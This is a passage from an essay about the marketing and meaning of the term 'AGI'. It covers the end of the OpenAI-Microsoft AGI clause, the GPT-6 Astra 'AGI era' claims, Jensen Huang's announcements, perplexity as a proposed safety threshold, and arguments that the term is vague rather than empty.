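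The expert panel was a reasonable answer to this conflict. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep receiving a share of revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition was unchanged. Two months later they replaced the arrangement with fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) says that payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both treat this as the end of the clause. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) notes that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce AGI, and concludes that the concept now matters almost entirely as a narrative.

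### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the clause ended. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but would let users decide whether Astra qualified. He finished with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Forlini reports that Brockman once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but now thinks it came in bits and pieces. When a reporter asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he answered that it was no longer a contractual trigger and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, which cites The New Stack.

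Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel. If the panel had agreed, OpenAI could have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. A refusal would have been public. By September, Brockman could say "AGI era" without either consequence. He might have said it anyway, but the end of the clause removed the only procedure outsiders had for formally rejecting the claim.

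Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X, without hedging, that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes his commercial interest in the claim. Nvidia sold OpenAI the more than 100,000 chips used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company that February. Huang's post said 400,000 more chips were "coming online next". He was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre, who had just called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". OpenAI's official account had announced Astra with benchmark results and did not use the term "AGI".

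According to Field's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'I think we've achieved AGI'*, Huang had made the same claim earlier in 2026, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI," and then seemed to take some of it back. TechSpot notes that his evidence then was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If AGI had arrived by then, Astra can't have been its arrival, unless he had changed his definition in between. He gave no definition the second time. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or the evidence that would be enough.

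Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement, but it also criticizes Marcus for changing the standard. He helped write the ten-domain definition of AGI under which GPT-5 scored 57%, then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence. People with nothing to sell can also change the standard, in this case by making it harder to meet.

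OpenAI's use of the term "AGI" seems to depend on how people receive its models. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. In August GPT-5 disappointed many people, and he said the term wasn't very useful. Then Astra impressed them, and Brockman brought the term back. This looks like salesmanship, but a company that used the term honestly would also use it more often after a better model. Readers could tell the two explanations apart if OpenAI had said beforehand what would count as AGI, but its charter definition is too loose for that.

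### Whether the word brings in money

The claim that talk of AGI helps companies raise money is plausible but hard to test. Goldman writes that it helped OpenAI raise billions. Hanna and Bender open their essay with Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a large investor in AI. When he and others announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025, Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon". But investors in OpenAI were also buying part of a fast-growing business, and nobody can observe how much it would have raised without talk of AGI.

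Public markets offer a little evidence, mostly against this view. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang's announcement did not move the market. One announcement is a weak test, since investors had already seen Astra's results and could discount a chip seller's enthusiasm.

Company filings are more informative, because executives face legal consequences for misleading investors in them. In *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, Caporal reports that the investment site The Motley Fool counted terms such as "AGI" and "superintelligence" in filings to the US financial regulator from January 2023 to mid-October 2026. It found 29 companies that had used such a term about their own business. Fourteen described AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk, as one would expect of a promotional word. But among 515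 large listed companies, 437 mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports and only Meta used any of the AGI terms. More companies would presumably use the word if it reliably attracted shareholders' money. The count can't settle the matter, because OpenAI, which has talked about AGI more than almost anyone, is not yet publicly traded.

Hanna and Bender say that companies escape accountability by talking about AGI, while Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Goldman that Altman was avoiding regulation by not talking about it. Tegmark compared him to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug, and said it was smarter for companies to discuss AGI only in private with investors.

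The same company might promise AGI to investors and play it down to legislators, so both accusations could be true. But if using the word and avoiding it are equally suspicious, neither choice is evidence of a motive. A critic would need to show that the company told the two audiences incompatible things at the same time.

### What replaces it

An executive who drops the term "AGI" no longer has to say whether the company has reached it. Altman told the 2025 conference that whether one declares "AGI victory" in 2026 or 2028 matters much less than whether progress continues along a smooth exponential curve. He may well be right about what matters to customers. This position also suits a company whose founding mission was to build AGI, because a rate of progress sets no endpoint that the company could fail to reach.

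Amodei describes "powerful AI" and a "country of geniuses" at more length in a 2024 essay, but these terms are no less promotional than the one he rejects. Anthropic was negotiating a $2 billion investment when he called AGI marketing, and a "country of geniuses" appeals to investors.

In October 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". About a month later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX were using the new term on calls with investors, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept to "AI", according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*. The term used to mean something far beyond human ability, but the order, taken literally, would apply it to all AI, including spam filters.

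Company heads can also compare AI with humans without using any of these labels. Altman told an audience in Abu Dhabi in late 2026 that AI had been mostly less smart than the smartest scientists at the start of the year and was now mostly smarter, according to 24tv.ua's *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу*. His claim uses a demanding reference population but no test, and retiring the term "AGI" would not have prevented it.

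OpenAI has proposed one replacement that is a real measurement. In an essay of 30 November 2026, described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it called for safety thresholds based mainly on perplexity, which it described as its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

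1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a value of 4 means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words.

Nobody can claim success on perplexity by changing its definition, because it has a set formula. A model's score still depends on which text it has to predict, whether it saw that text in training, and how it divides text into pieces, so a regulator would have to fix all of these before comparing companies. Because the formula doesn't involve people, a perplexity threshold could trigger a safety rule without anyone having to agree on what "human-level" means.

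### Vague or empty

A term used to sell products can still have a precise meaning. James Watt promoted "horsepower" to sell steam engines to people who owned horses. Horses differ in strength at least as much as people differ in intelligence, so the term could have remained a vague sales claim. It became a unit because Watt fixed it at 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute, regardless of what any particular horse could do.

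"AGI" also began outside advertising. Goldman traces it to a 1997 article by the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and are usable wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss adopted the term in the early 2000s. According to Voss, they meant a system that could learn to reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can. Musser describes their circle as outsiders in a field where anyone who talked about real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". They wanted a name that distinguished their goal from the narrow programs of the time.

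"AGI" is a vague term rather than an empty one. A vague word has clear cases even though its border is disputed. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs make a man not bald, but some men are bald. An empty word has no clear cases, and no observation would make its users withdraw it. A chess program is not AGI under any serious definition, and a machine that could learn and do everything people can would qualify under nearly all of them.

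The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the term AGI to "the Bay Area", which is precise enough for someone setting out from far away but too vague for someone who has arrived and needs an address. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She argues that the vagueness matters because machines' abilities are very uneven, so they can satisfy one definition years before another. If they had improved evenly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, they would have met all the definitions at about the same time. She thinks the word stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but clearly below human level in most ways.

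Toner wants people to name the event they have in mind, such as AI that fully automates AI research, adapts as well as a person does, or could keep itself running without humans. This is better because each event would have different consequences. Fully automated AI research, for example, could speed up AI progress enormously while most jobs stayed as they were. "Fully" and "as well as" are vague too, but less so. Her other suggestion, that "superintelligence" was still distant enough to serve as a direction, has become less convincing since the president's order.

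Someone's use of "AGI" is empty if they refuse to let anything count against it. Huang's announcement comes close, since he gave no definition and had already made the claim once on different grounds. Other people's verdicts on the same model do not look empty. They disagree about the definition, but each points to something that others can check. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models became general years ago because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet.

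An ordinary product review can define AGI and test a model against that definition. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people can do on a computer, which he says excludes physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. He gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 hard tasks, including turning a tiny keyboard into a games console and launching a business, and concludes that it is "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. Both uses of "most" in his definition are vague, and a handful of tasks chosen by one enthusiastic user is a small sample, but a reader who disagrees can use the definition to choose further tasks to test.
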